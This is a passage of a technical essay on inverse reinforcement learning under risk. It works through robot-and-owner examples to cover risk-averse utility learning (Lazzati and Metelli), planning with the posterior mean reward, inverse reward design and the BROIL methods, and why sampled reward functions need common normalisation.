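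The equivalence holds for expected utility but not for every kind of caution. An owner who judges by CVaR at q = 0.2 is indifferent between a courier who breaks one vase in five and one who breaks every second vase, because the worst fifth of cases is all breakages with either courier. Any risk-neutral owner who prefers whole vases to broken ones would prefer the first courier.

The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an ambiguity is tolerable in an application if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result there. This holds for a robot that only has to decide which couriers to trust with vases, because it should choose the same couriers under both explanations. The ambiguity matters, however, if a vase will certainly fall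 off its shelf and break unless the robot takes several actions whose rewards to the owner total −70. The robot should save the vase if a breakage is worth −100, but not if it is worth −50 and the owner merely dislikes gambling, because no gamble is involved.

### Rewards that add up

In the rescue, unlike the earlier choices, several rewards add up, and this breaks the equivalence. A person who is cautious about the total cares about U(r₁ + r₂), whereas a risk-neutral agent with transformed rewards adds U(r₁) and U(r₂). If U is the square root and both rewards are 1, the total has a utility of 1.41, but the separate utilities sum to 2. No other reward per step solves this, because the second reward would have to be worth less when the first was large, and a reward function of the current state and action can't depend on the first. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that no such reward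 function ranks all policies as an increasing transformation of the return does, unless the transformation is a straight line.

Their standard is demanding because it concerns the ranking of all policies, including bad ones. They also show that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward function. A learner that has only seen the owner follow one such policy can therefore always find a risk-neutral explanation.

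People who care about totals don't always follow such a rule. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) give the example of a person who reaches the same state either with an empty wallet or with at least €1,000 already earned. In that state, the person can take a safe €50 or a gamble that brings €150 or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to take the €50 if their wallet is empty and to gamble if they have already earned at least €1,000.

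A person with square-root utility would choose a safe €50 over a 50% chance of €150 when their wallet is empty, but would gamble when it holds €1,000. With an empty wallet, the safe option has a utility of √50 = 7.07 and the gamble has an expected utility of ½√150 = 6.12. With €1,000, the figures are √1050 = 32.40 and ½√1150 + ½√1000 = 32.77. A risk-neutral person compares €50 with an expected €75 in both cases, so they gamble both times. Another reward function could make them take the safe option, but they would then take it with €1,000 in the wallet too. Both choices can be optimal for them only if the two options are exactly tied, and then it would be a coincidence that their choice changed with the wallet.

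Some cautious people make the same choice however much money they have already earned, because with an exponential utility, that money multiplies the utility of both options by the same factor. In this test, an owner who judges totals by entropic risk would therefore look like a risk-neutral owner with different rewards.

The trace also disappears if the learner treats the money in the wallet as part of the state. A reward function can then give a reward of U(total) at the end and nothing before, and a risk-neutral agent with that reward function behaves exactly like the cautious person. Lazzati and Metelli use this device, which they take from Bäuerle and Rieder, to compute optimal behaviour, but they reject it as a way of inferring rewards. A learner that doesn't know the reward function doesn't know how much is in the wallet, so it would have to include the whole history of states and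 actions in the state, and the number of states would become very large. Behaviour can therefore rule out a risk-neutral explanation only if the designer restricts the candidates to reward functions that ignore the past.

### Learning the utility when the reward is known

In Lazzati and Metelli's model, the demonstrator takes H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and chooses the policy that maximises

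E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

The utility function U can be any continuous, strictly increasing function with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. Fixing these two values loses no generality, because stretching or shifting a utility function doesn't change any choices. A linear U means risk neutrality, a concave U means risk aversion, and a convex U means risk seeking. U can also be concave for small returns and convex for large ones, or the reverse. In a four-step example with utilities between 0 and 4, the best policy that ignores the running total of rewards falls 0.5 short of the best policy overall.

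If the transitions are deterministic, U has no effect on behaviour, because every plan leads to one certain return and an increasing function keeps returns in the same order. So the robot could learn about the owner's reward function from the boxes of letters, but not about the owner's risk attitude.

Lazzati and Metelli distinguish between learning U when the reward function is known, learning the reward function when U is known, and learning both. They call learning both the most interesting and the hardest problem, but they leave it to future work and assume the reward function is known.

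Even with a known reward function, behaviour in one environment seldom determines the utility function U. In a two-step example from Lazzati and Metelli, the demonstrator prefers an action that returns 1, 1.5 or 2 with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 to one that returns 1 or 1.5 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The chosen action has the lower mean, 1.35 against 1.4, so the demonstrator can't be risk-neutral. With U(2) set to 2, the choice otherwise shows only that U(1.5) is at most ⅔(1 + U(1)). Curves with U(1) = 0.2 and U(1) = 1.6 can both satisfy this. Lazzati and Metelli call the set of all utility functions that make the observed policy optimal the *feasible set*.

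They then construct cases in which two utility functions in the feasible set imply different choices. In one, the demonstrator prefers an equal chance of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 to a coin toss between 0.25 and 0.75. Two utility functions that fit this choice differ only in whether a return of 0.75 is worth 0.02 or 0.99. In a new environment, the coin toss is replaced by a 30% chance of 1 and otherwise nothing, which scores 0.597 under both functions. If 0.75 is worth 0.02, the demonstrator's old choice scores 0.505 and they should switch to the new gamble. If it is worth 0.99, the old choice scores 0.748 and they should keep it. Predictions can also fail when the rewards change but the probabilities stay the same.

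An apprentice that infers a utility function from a demonstrator's choices can choose badly even in the environment where it observed them. Suppose the demonstrator takes a sure return of 0.5 over a 9% chance of 1. One utility function consistent with this choice values the two options equally, so an apprentice that adopted it could take the gamble. Under another, the sure return is worth 1.099 and the gamble 0.099, so if that is the demonstrator's true utility function, the apprentice loses nearly all the available utility. These functions were picked by hand to show that the failure is possible, and they don't establish how often a typical set of feasible functions misleads. Copying the observed actions directly would avoid this mistake, as Lazzati and Metelli note, but it gives no guidance in a new environment.

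### Several environments

Even when the demonstrator is risk-neutral, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning cannot fully determine the reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that, if the demonstrator's choices follow a Boltzmann-type formula, behaviour determines the reward function only up to *potential shaping*, however rich the data. Shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward for each action, where s′ is the next state. Over a whole run, these additions cancel on average except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.

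Skalse and colleagues define another transformation, for reward functions that may depend on the next state, which moves reward between an action's possible next states while preserving the mean. If a courier breaks one vase in ten, rewards of +10 for arrival and −50 for breakage could become 4 for either. A risk-neutral owner behaves the same way under both reward functions, but the standard deviation of the return falls from 18 to 0. If the robot is risk-averse and evaluates the learned rewards using CVaR at q = 0.2, it gets −20 under the original rewards and 4 under the altered ones. A risk-neutral demonstrator's behaviour can therefore fail to show how reward varies between outcomes, which is information a risk-averse learner needs.

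A second courier with a breakage rate of 0.3 would expose the difference, because sending the vase would be worth −8 under the original rewards but still 4 under the altered ones. More generally, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward function will transfer to new environments if the learner has seen environments whose transition matrices are linearly independent, even if it remains partly unidentified.

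Observing the demonstrator in more environments also helps identify their risk attitude. If one utility function governs their behaviour everywhere, it must lie in the feasible set of every environment, so each new environment can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with at least three states, two actions and two steps, the overlap shrinks to the true utility function if the learner sees every deterministic optimal policy in every possible environment. Nobody could collect all that data, but the proof is constructive and shows that the environments worth building are simple questions about gambles.

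CATY-UL, one of two algorithms offered for finite data, tests a candidate utility function. For each environment, it estimates the demonstrator's return distribution from the recorded runs and computes its expected utility under the candidate. It then plans the best policy for the candidate and measures how far the demonstrator's expected utility falls short of that policy's. The candidate passes if the shortfalls add up to no more than a chosen tolerance.

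TRACTOR-UL searches for one good candidate curve. It starts from some curve, plans the best policy for it and compares that policy's return distribution with the demonstrator's. It lowers the curve at returns that the planned policy reaches more often and raises it at returns that the demonstrator reaches more often. It then moves to the nearest curve that never falls and never rises too steeply. After repeating this cycle, it averages the curves it has visited. Both algorithms round returns to a grid, because the number of exact totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data requirements are polynomial in the number of states, actions, steps and environments.

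### Fifteen players

Lazzati and Metelli tested this on 15 lab members with a game of five moves and four levels. At each move, a player could stay, which paid €0, €30, €100 or €500 depending on the level. They could try to climb a level, which paid nothing and succeeded one time in three. Or they could cash in, which paid twice as much as staying but carried a one-in-five risk of dropping a level (except at the lowest). Players started on the €30 level and knew all the rules. They stated what they would do for about thirty combinations of level, move number and money earned so far.

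Ten of the 15 players gave answers that depended on the money they had already earned. This shows the wallet effect in real players, though the sample is tiny, and is direct evidence against models in which only the current state counts. It is weaker evidence for this utility model, because one careless answer among thirty can also produce that dependence.

They next asked which utility curve fitted the answers best. Their measure of misfit is the share of the best possible expected utility that a player's policy gives up. Averaged over the 15 players, the square root did best:

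| Utility curve | Average misfit | Misfit of a player who earns a certain 28% less than the best possible amount |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (risk-neutral) | 28% | 28% |
| Square root (risk-averse) | 13% | 15% |
| Square (risk-seeking) | 45% | 48% |

Lazzati and Metelli take the square root's lower misfit as a point against the risk-neutral model, but the last column gives reason to doubt this. A square root shrinks proportional differences and a square magnifies them, so the same shortfall in money produces nearly the same ranking of the curves by itself, whatever the players' attitude to risk. For three players, all three curves had a misfit of about 1%, so behaviour in one environment may reveal little.

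The same ambiguity affected TRACTOR-UL. When fitted to one player's answers, it produced curves with similar shapes but different positions, depending on its starting point. It also worked best with very large steps, which Lazzati and Metelli attribute partly to the large number of curves that fit. In simulated problems with up to 1,000 states and 20 actions, it needed more rounds of adjustment when environments were added, but not when the problem was larger.

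### Finished outcomes and lotteries

A learner can also ask questions, and in preference learning it often asks a person which of two trajectories, or complete records of what happened, is better. Skalse and colleagues model the answers as a ranking of trajectories by return, so no amount of this data can distinguish two reward functions that produce the same ranking. An increasing utility function leaves the ranking of returns unchanged, so the answers don't depend on the person's risk attitude. For example, when an owner compares a vase that a courier delivered with a vase that stayed at home, the delivery has already succeeded, so cautious and reckless owners alike choose the delivered vase. A robot that concludes from this answer that sending vases is better than keeping them has ignored the risk that a vase won't arrive.

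Noisy answers carry more information under the Boltzmann likelihood, because the frequency of mistakes then reflects the size of the differences in reward as well as their order. But this frequency measures how consistently the owner chooses, and someone who chooses inconsistently between two guaranteed outcomes need not have any particular attitude to gambling between them.

To learn about risk attitude, the robot has to ask about lotteries. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms acts as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. One of the axioms, continuity, gives a way to measure that function. If a person ranks three outcomes as best, middle and worst, then for some probability p they are indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best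 with probability p and the worst otherwise. Asking the person for that p is called the *standard gamble*. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the utility of the middle outcome is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

For the vase, the best outcome is a safe arrival, the worst is a breakage, and keeping the vase at home lies between them. Suppose the owner would be indifferent between keeping the vase and sending it if the courier delivered 95 vases in 100 intact. Keeping the vase then has a utility of 0.95. With rewards of 10 for a safe arrival, 3 for keeping the vase and −50 for a breakage, a risk-neutral owner would have answered (3 + 50) / (10 + 50) = 0.88. A robot can conclude that the owner is cautious if it knows these rewards, but not otherwise, because a risk-neutral owner for whom a breakage is worth −130 would also have answered 0.95. The standard gamble measures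 U(r), which is all that can be measured when there is only one payoff.

Lazzati and Metelli prove their result about many environments with a series of standard gambles in which the middle outcome is a known total reward. They can't compare every total with a lottery between 0 and H, because both branches of a lottery begin with the same action and so share its reward. They ask three overlapping questions: which lottery between H and 1 is worth the same to the demonstrator as a sure 1.5, which lottery between 1.5 and 0.5 is worth a sure 1, and which lottery between 1 and 0 is worth a sure 0.5. If H = 2 and the demonstrator's utility is √(2y), the chances of getting the larger total in these lotteries are about 0.54, 0.57 and 0.71. The only value of U(1) that fits all three answers is 1.41. Finding the utility of any other total then takes one more question.

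The 15 players also answered standard gamble questions. For each of eight amounts from €10 to €2,000, they stated what chance of winning €5,000, with nothing otherwise, would be as good as having the amount for certain. The resulting personal utility curves had an average misfit of 22% in the five-move game, against 28% for the straight line. They fitted ten players better than the line did and three worse. For one player the misfit dropped from 56% to 2%, and for another it rose from 58% to 76%. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't carry over their attitude from a single gamble to a series of decisions. If so, a robot that elicits its owner's utility with single gambles may mispredict how the owner would handle a week of deliveries.

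Asking both kinds of question may help separate reward from risk attitude when neither is known. Suppose the owner considers certain delivery of two glasses as good as certain delivery of one bowl, and no delivery counts as zero. If rewards add up, the bowl is worth twice as much as one glass. A risk-neutral owner would then be indifferent between one glass for certain and a coin toss between the bowl and nothing, so an owner who prefers the glass is cautious. However, a second glass may be worth less to someone who already has one. The bowl would then be worth less than twice the first glass, and the owner could prefer the glass to the coin toss without being cautious.

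## How reward uncertainty enters the learner's planning

After observing the owner's behaviour, the robot has a posterior over reward hypotheses and must choose a policy. It could choose the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the hypotheses according to their probabilities. If it plans this way and can't learn anything more before it acts, its choice depends only on the average reward function, not on the spread of its posterior.

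### Why the mean is enough

A policy and a transition function together determine how often the learner will take each action in each state, on average and with later visits discounted. This number is the *occupancy* u(s, a). The expected return of policy π is

ρ(π, R) = Σ u(s, a) R(s, a), summing over all states and actions

The occupancies already average over everything that might happen, and they don't depend on R. The expected return is therefore linear in the reward function, so an average over the posterior can move inside the sum:

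E[ρ(π, R)] = Σ u(s, a) E[R(s, a)] = ρ(π, E[R])

A policy's expected return averaged over all the reward hypotheses equals its expected return under the posterior mean reward function. Since this holds for every policy, the same policy is best under both. Ramachandran and Amir prove this and conclude that the learner can solve one ordinary planning problem with the mean reward instead of a much harder one over the whole posterior.

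In the letters example, with a posterior of 0.9 for clutter, the mean reward for throwing out a box is 4. The robot throws the box out because the attic is worth only 3. A robot that was certain the reward was exactly 4 would do the same, and so would one that gave even odds to +58 and −50.

A robot that plans with the mean reward function still takes unlikely disasters into account. If throwing out treasured letters had a reward of −5,000 instead of −50, the mean reward for throwing the letters out would fall to −491, and the robot would use the attic. A robot that planned with the most probable reward function would throw them out even then. Ramachandran and Amir also prefer the mean to the most probable function, because the posterior in these problems typically has several peaks.

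Their theorem is slightly too broad. They measure the loss from following a policy by taking the gap in each state between the best achievable value and the policy's value, then combining the gaps with a norm. They claim that the policy that is optimal for the mean reward minimises the expected loss for every norm. But they prove only that this policy minimises the expected gap in each state separately, which is enough if the norm adds the gaps but not if it takes the largest.

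Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses and two starting states. In the first state, the policy loses 10 under hypothesis 1, and the alternative action loses 11 under hypothesis 2. In the second state, the hypotheses are swapped. The policy's largest loss across the two states is therefore 10 under either hypothesis. Switching to the alternative in the second state puts both losses under hypothesis 1, so the largest loss is 11 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2, or 5.5 on average. A robot with one starting state doesn't face this problem.

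### When the spread matters

The argument assumes that the robot must commit to a policy before it learns anything more. If it can ask the owner first, it can choose a different policy for each answer. The value of the decision is then E[max ρ(π, R)], where the best policy is chosen separately for each reward function. This is never lower than max E[ρ(π, R)], where one policy is chosen for all of them. That is why a reliable answer about the letters raised the value from 4 to 9.3, whereas a robot already certain that the value was 4 would have gained nothing by asking.

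Methods that choose their own questions need the full posterior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses it to choose the starting state for the next demonstration, aiming for the largest reduction in uncertainty or improvement in the apprentice's performance.

If the learner will get no more information about the reward, the spread of its beliefs about the reward affects its choice only when the planning criterion is nonlinear in the expected return. CVaR and the worst case are two such criteria. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues chose the worst case in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), after remarking that maximising expected reward would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve".

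### Planning for the worst reward function

Inverse reward design starts from a reward function that a designer has written down, called the proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as evidence of what the designer wants, much as inverse reinforcement learning treats behaviour. They assume that designers test their proxies in a training environment, so a proxy is likely if it produces good behaviour there:

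P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward, in training, of the behaviour the proxy produces)

The test domain, Lavaland, is a grid on which a robot has to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. The training maps contain 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps add 5% lava, which the designer never thought about. Because the weight on lava could not have affected the robot's behaviour in training, the proxy provides almost no evidence about that weight, and the posterior over it remains wide.

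Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample a set of reward functions from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose lowest reward across the samples is highest. A planner that used the mean reward could walk through the lava if the good and bad hypotheses about it balanced out. In the simplest versions of Lavaland, where the robot could recognise each type of terrain, planning for the worst case kept the robot out of the lava far more reliably than following the proxy literally. It also helped when the robot had only 50-dimensional raw observations and no lava detector. The task became much harder for every method when the designer defined the proxy on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

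The planner can select one worst-case reward function for the whole trajectory or a new one at every step. Choosing at every step is more conservative because the planner can treat grass as terrible at one step and dirt as terrible at the next, even if no single reward function rates both as terrible. It was nevertheless more robust in the researchers' preliminary trials. They suspect this was because they had only a limited sample of reward functions. With one choice per trajectory, a single sampled function has to assign low reward to every dangerous terrain, whereas with a choice at every step, it's enough for each dangerous terrain to receive low reward from at least one sampled function.

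Worst-case planning takes account of a hypothesis's probability only through the chance that the hypothesis appears in the sample. In the example of the letters, a sample of 10 reward functions includes the "treasure" hypothesis 65% of the time, and a sample of 50 includes it 99.5% of the time. The robot's caution would thus depend on the sample size, which has nothing to do with the owner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a pot of gold, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines active learning with this kind of cautious planning.

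A simpler approach is to build the caution into a single reward function before the robot sets off. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) compute a posterior over each terrain's reward weight and measure its entropy, which is highest when all the weights are equally likely. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, they give the terrain the lowest candidate weight. Otherwise, they use the posterior mean. The robot can then use an ordinary planner. In a simulated village, the robot avoided dangerous terrain completely in two of three scenarios and spent less time on it than related methods did in all three. However, entropy depends only on how evenly the probability is spread, so a terrain that is certainly fairly good but might be worth 8, 9 or 10 would get the same low weight as one that might be lethal.

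Worst-case planning doesn't need a posterior at all. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy and an existing reference policy. They consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and maximise the expected return under the worst of these functions. If the proxy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and the true reward has standard deviation 1, a new policy π improves on the reference policy by at least

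r × E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[proxy]²)

Here E[proxy] is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how far its occupancies differ from those of the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among three actions with proxy rewards of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the new policy always takes the first. Then χ² is 2, and the guaranteed improvement is 0.79 at r = 0.9 but zero at r = 0.5. At r = 0.5, the worst-case reward function assigns the three actions 0, 1.22 and −1.22, so the best action ranks only second under the proxy. The guarantee doesn't cover actions the reference policy never takes, because their worst-case reward can be arbitrarily low. In five test environments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case returns than those of an earlier method that uses a single proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy.

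### Between the mean and the worst case

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced a method known as BROIL that retains the posterior probabilities and lets the designer choose how cautious to be. It works as follows:

1. Sample N reward functions R₁, …, R_N from the posterior, or from a prior if there are no demonstrations.
2. For a given policy, compute the expected return ρᵢ under each sampled reward function.
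3. Score the policy by λ × (the mean of the ρᵢ) + (1 − λ) × (the CVaR of the ρᵢ at level q).
4. Find the policy with the highest score.

The score is the posterior mean at λ = 1 and the CVaR at λ = 0. Brown and colleagues write CVaR levels the other way round, so their 0.99 is q = 0.01 here. They usually measure performance by expected return, but can also use the margin over the demonstrator.

The last step is a linear program. A program can search over occupancies instead of policies, subject to the constraint that the visits to each state match the arrivals there, and each ρᵢ is linear in the occupancies. CVaR also has a convenient form:

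CVaR = max over σ of [σ − (1/q) × the mean of max(0, σ − ρᵢ)]

For the letters at q = 0.2, the best σ is 10, and the formula gives 10 − 5 × 0.1 × 60 = −20, as before. The program adds one variable for each shortfall max(0, σ − ρᵢ) and solves for σ and the occupancies together. Dividing each occupancy by the total for its state gives the probability that the policy takes that action in that state.

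BROIL does not account for outcome risk, because its second step averages over outcomes before its third step applies CVaR. Take q = 0.2 and λ = 0.5. Sending the vase has an expected return of 4 under the only reward function the robot considers possible, so its mean and CVaR are both 4, and the robot sends it. It would do the same for any gamble with a mean of 4 under that reward function, however wide the range of outcomes. Throwing out the letters also has a mean of 4, but its CVaR is −20, so it scores −8 and the robot uses the attic instead. The robot would throw them out only if λ were above 0.958.

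Brown and colleagues contrast BROIL, which addresses uncertainty about the reward, with methods such as risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning, which address the risk from random transitions and try to match the demonstrator's attitude to that risk. BROIL does not try to match that attitude, so its policies could be safer than the demonstrations.

Averaging first also makes the computation much faster. Once it had the reward samples, BROIL solved a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop. Brown and colleagues report that an earlier method for optimising CVaR over outcomes, with a known reward function, takes two hours on a grid of similar size.

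One argument for a tunable λ is that a self-driving car that meets a strange object should be more cautious than a robot vacuum cleaner that meets a strange floor pattern, because the car's mistakes are worse. But a reward function that penalises collisions heavily enough already makes a risk-neutral car cautious, as the −5,000 penalty did for the letters. The case for adding CVaR is stronger when the designer doubts that the posterior gives disasters the right probability, or thinks a large loss from misreading the person is worse than its effect on the average suggests.

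### The machine-replacement experiment

In their first experiment, Brown and colleagues considered a factory with many machines and expensive parts. Each machine passes through four stages of ageing, and at each stage the factory can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but the prior over that cost has a long upper tail that grows as the machine ages. Replacement costs follow a normal distribution. There were no demonstrations, so they sampled 2,000 reward functions from the prior and set CVaR to average the worst 1%, or 20 samples.

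With λ = 1, the best policy never repaired anything, because doing nothing had a higher expected return. As λ fell, the policy became more likely to repair machines. With λ = 0, it always repaired in the fourth stage and randomised in the second and third. A small reduction in expected return produced a large improvement in CVaR.

BROIL treats the cost of neglect as a fixed but unknown number that applies to every machine. This is reward uncertainty rather than outcome risk, even though a neglected machine may break down at random. If each breakdown were an independent draw from the same distribution, the factory could average its losses over many machines. BROIL would then compute the mean cost and never repair, whatever λ was.

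A second experiment used a single demonstration on a grid with white and red cells. The demonstrator visited only white cells, leaving the penalty for red cells uncertain. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from the posterior and computed the CVaR as the average of the worst 5%. The policy optimized for the mean reward cut through the red cells. With λ = 0, the policy still took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells also carried a penalty in some hypotheses, which would have made a long detour worse. A worst-case method from 2008 avoided red cells altogether but sometimes took a long time to finish.

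BROIL's policies had better expected returns and CVaR than the alternatives. However, Brown and colleagues evaluated all the policies on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised for, so the comparison confirms that the optimisation works but doesn't show that a real demonstrator would be better off.

### Learning without a model of the world

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) replaced the program with gradual trial and error. Their method, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores every recorded trajectory under every reward hypothesis, and averages each hypothesis's scores to estimate its ρᵢ. It then adjusts the policy to make actions with high rewards more likely, giving extra weight to the hypotheses under which the policy currently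 does worst. At q = 0.05 and λ = 0.8, a hypothesis in the worst group counts six times as much as an equally probable one outside it. At λ = 1, there is no extra weight, and the method becomes ordinary training on the posterior mean reward.

Javed and colleagues first gave the learner a prior and no demonstrations. In one task, a simulated robot could reach its goal faster by crossing grey areas with an unknown bonus. The bonus averaged +5 but had a 5% chance of being −500. (Their formula subtracts the bonus, but it should be added to match their text and results.) With a high λ the robot drove straight through the grey areas, and with a low λ it went around them. Training became unstable near λ = 0, where the policy had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2. They think this is probably because hypotheses abruptly enter and leave the worst group during training. Replacing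 CVaR with entropic risk, which changes smoothly, gave similar results.

Bayesian REX inferred the posterior over reward functions from a few comparisons between demonstrations. On its own, this method trains a policy on the mean reward function. In TrashBot, a robot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border after learning from three comparisons. In Reacher, a robot arm had to reach a target without entering a region that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

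| Task and measure | PG-BROIL | Bayesian REX (mean reward) | Best of four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: pieces of rubbish collected | 8.4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| TrashBot: steps in the grey border | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Reacher: steps at the target | 102.0 | 94.5 | 39.9 |
| Reacher: steps in the unfamiliar region | 1.7 | 13.5 | 2.1 |

In a third task, the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL outscored its opponent by 23.9 hits on average, while no other method had an average margin above 1.7. One of those methods, risk-averse imitation learning, applies CVaR to trajectories under a single learned reward function. It collected only 1.1 pieces of rubbish in TrashBot. Javed and colleagues attribute this to the method addressing outcome risk when the task was difficult because the reward was ambiguous, though the method also learns the reward differently from PG-BROIL.

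The posterior-mean result implies that no policy can beat the best policy for the mean reward function on average over the posterior. When PG-BROIL does better than Bayesian REX on the real task, either the mean is a poor guide to the true reward function or training failed to find a good policy for the mean. In TrashBot, the mean reward function gave about as much reward for staying in the white area as for collecting rubbish, so it was a poor guide to what the experimenters wanted. In Reacher, the experimenters counted time in the unfamiliar region as a failure, so cautious policies were bound to look good, but a large reward in that region would have reversed the result.

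Javed and colleagues also reported the best λ they had tried for TrashBot (0.8) and Boxing (0.3), but a designer couldn't identify the best value without knowing the true reward function. Each method had only three training runs in Reacher and Boxing, and the standard deviations of time at the target in Reacher were 60 steps or more, so the gap between 102.0 and 94.5 steps means little.

### Hedging with a coin

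Averaging over outcomes first can favour randomised policies, as it did for the factory repairs. Suppose the owner wants to give a vase to one of two nieces, and the robot considers each equally likely to be the intended recipient. Giving it to the right niece is worth 10, and giving it to the wrong one is worth 0. The two actions have expected returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10) under the two hypotheses. At q = 0.5, CVaR is the worse of the two numbers, so each action scores 0.

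If the robot flips a coin to choose a niece, its expected return is 5 under either hypothesis, so BROIL with λ = 0 gives this policy a score of 5. But the vase still goes to one niece, and the result is 10 or 0 with equal probability, just as if the robot had picked a niece without a coin. Flipping the coin turns reward uncertainty into outcome risk, which BROIL doesn't measure.

Applying CVaR to the actual returns would remove the advantage of randomising. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, when the reward function is fixed and CVaR applies to the outcomes, randomising can't improve on the best deterministic policy, provided that policy can keep track of the rewards so far. BROIL computes the shortfall, max(0, σ − return), from the policy's average return, while CVaR over outcomes computes it for each actual return and then averages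 the results. With σ = 5, the coin flip has no shortfall under BROIL because its average return is 5, but its actual returns of 10 and 0 give an average shortfall of 2.5 under CVaR over outcomes.

Randomising does hedge the risk when the same policy runs many times. If the robot has a hundred vases to give and flips a coin for each, the total will be about 500 whichever niece the owner prefers, with a standard deviation of 50. Sending them all to one niece would bring 1,000 or nothing. The factory's many machines are in the same position, so its policy makes sense if the factory carries out the repairs independently. Even then, the robot doesn't need the coin, because it could give each niece fifty vases.

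If a decision will happen only once, the designer could search only deterministic policies. But their occupancies don't form the continuous range that the linear program needs, so the computation would be harder.

### Counting caution twice

BROIL plans risk-aversely over a posterior on reward functions. Brown and colleagues compute that posterior with the standard likelihood, which assumes the demonstrator is risk-neutral. If the demonstrator is cautious about gambles, the learner mistakes that caution for a stronger dislike of bad outcomes, and risk-averse planning then adds further caution.

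Consider again the owner who refuses to hand the vase to the courier, for whom a breakage is really worth −50 and who judges gambles by CVaR at q = 0.2. From even odds between breakage costs of 50 and 100, one refusal raised the probability of 100 to 0.785 under the risk-neutral likelihood and left it at 0.5 under the correct one. Now return to the vase that will certainly fall and break unless the robot does something else the owner dislikes. The owner would want the robot to give up at most 50 to save it. The robot's limit depends on both the likelihood and the planner:

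| Likelihood used for the refusal | Planner uses the mean | Planner uses BROIL (λ = 0.5, q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for the owner's caution | 75 | 88 |
| Risk-neutral | 89 | 95 |

All four limits are too high. The limit of 75 results from the robot's ignorance, which better evidence could correct, and BROIL's caution raises it to 88. The risk-neutral likelihood adds an error that grows with the number of refusals. After five refusals, the robot assigns nearly all probability to the higher cost, and its limit is practically 100 with either planner. BROIL's caution can't help then, because it protects only against hypotheses that still have some probability.

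The effect on gambles depends on whether the planner is also cautious about outcomes. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies caution to both kinds of uncertainty. The owner would accept a courier who breaks up to 2.3% of vases. A robot that maximises expected return and is convinced the breakage cost is 100 accepts up to 6.4%. With the true cost of 50 it would accept up to 11.7%, so the inflated cost partly makes up for its lack of caution about outcomes. But if the robot also applies CVaR at q = 0.2 to the outcomes, its limit falls to 1.3%, and it rejects couriers that even this very cautious owner would use.

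The BROIL and PG-BROIL experiments couldn't have exposed this problem. The factory experiment had no demonstrator, and moves on the red and white grid were deterministic, so a demonstrator's attitude to gambles had no effect on their route. PG-BROIL learned from comparisons between finished trajectories, in which the outcomes of the gambles were already settled.

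## Why sampled reward functions need a common zero and scale

In the letters example, putting a box in the attic was worth 3 whether the owner saw the letters as clutter or as treasures. Adding 100 to every value under the "treasure" hypothesis makes throwing a box out worth 50 and putting it in the attic worth 103. An owner who treasures the letters still prefers the attic by 53, so the hypothesis predicts the same behaviour as before. But a robot that judges by CVaR at q = 0.2 now throws the box out, because doing so scores 10 instead of −20, while the attic still scores 3.

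An example with two actions and two equally likely hypotheses shows the problem. Action X is worth 5 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2, and action Y is worth 4 and 10. At q = 0.5, CVaR is the lower of the two values, which is 0 for X and 4 for Y, so the robot prefers Y. Adding 100 under hypothesis 2 changes the values to 5 and 100 for X, and 4 and 110 for Y. The lower values are now 5 and 4, so the robot prefers X. Both come from hypothesis 1, so the 10 that the owner would lose under hypothesis 2 by getting X instead of Y no longer affects the choice. A robot that maximises the posterior mean would choose Y both times, because the addition raises both means by 50.

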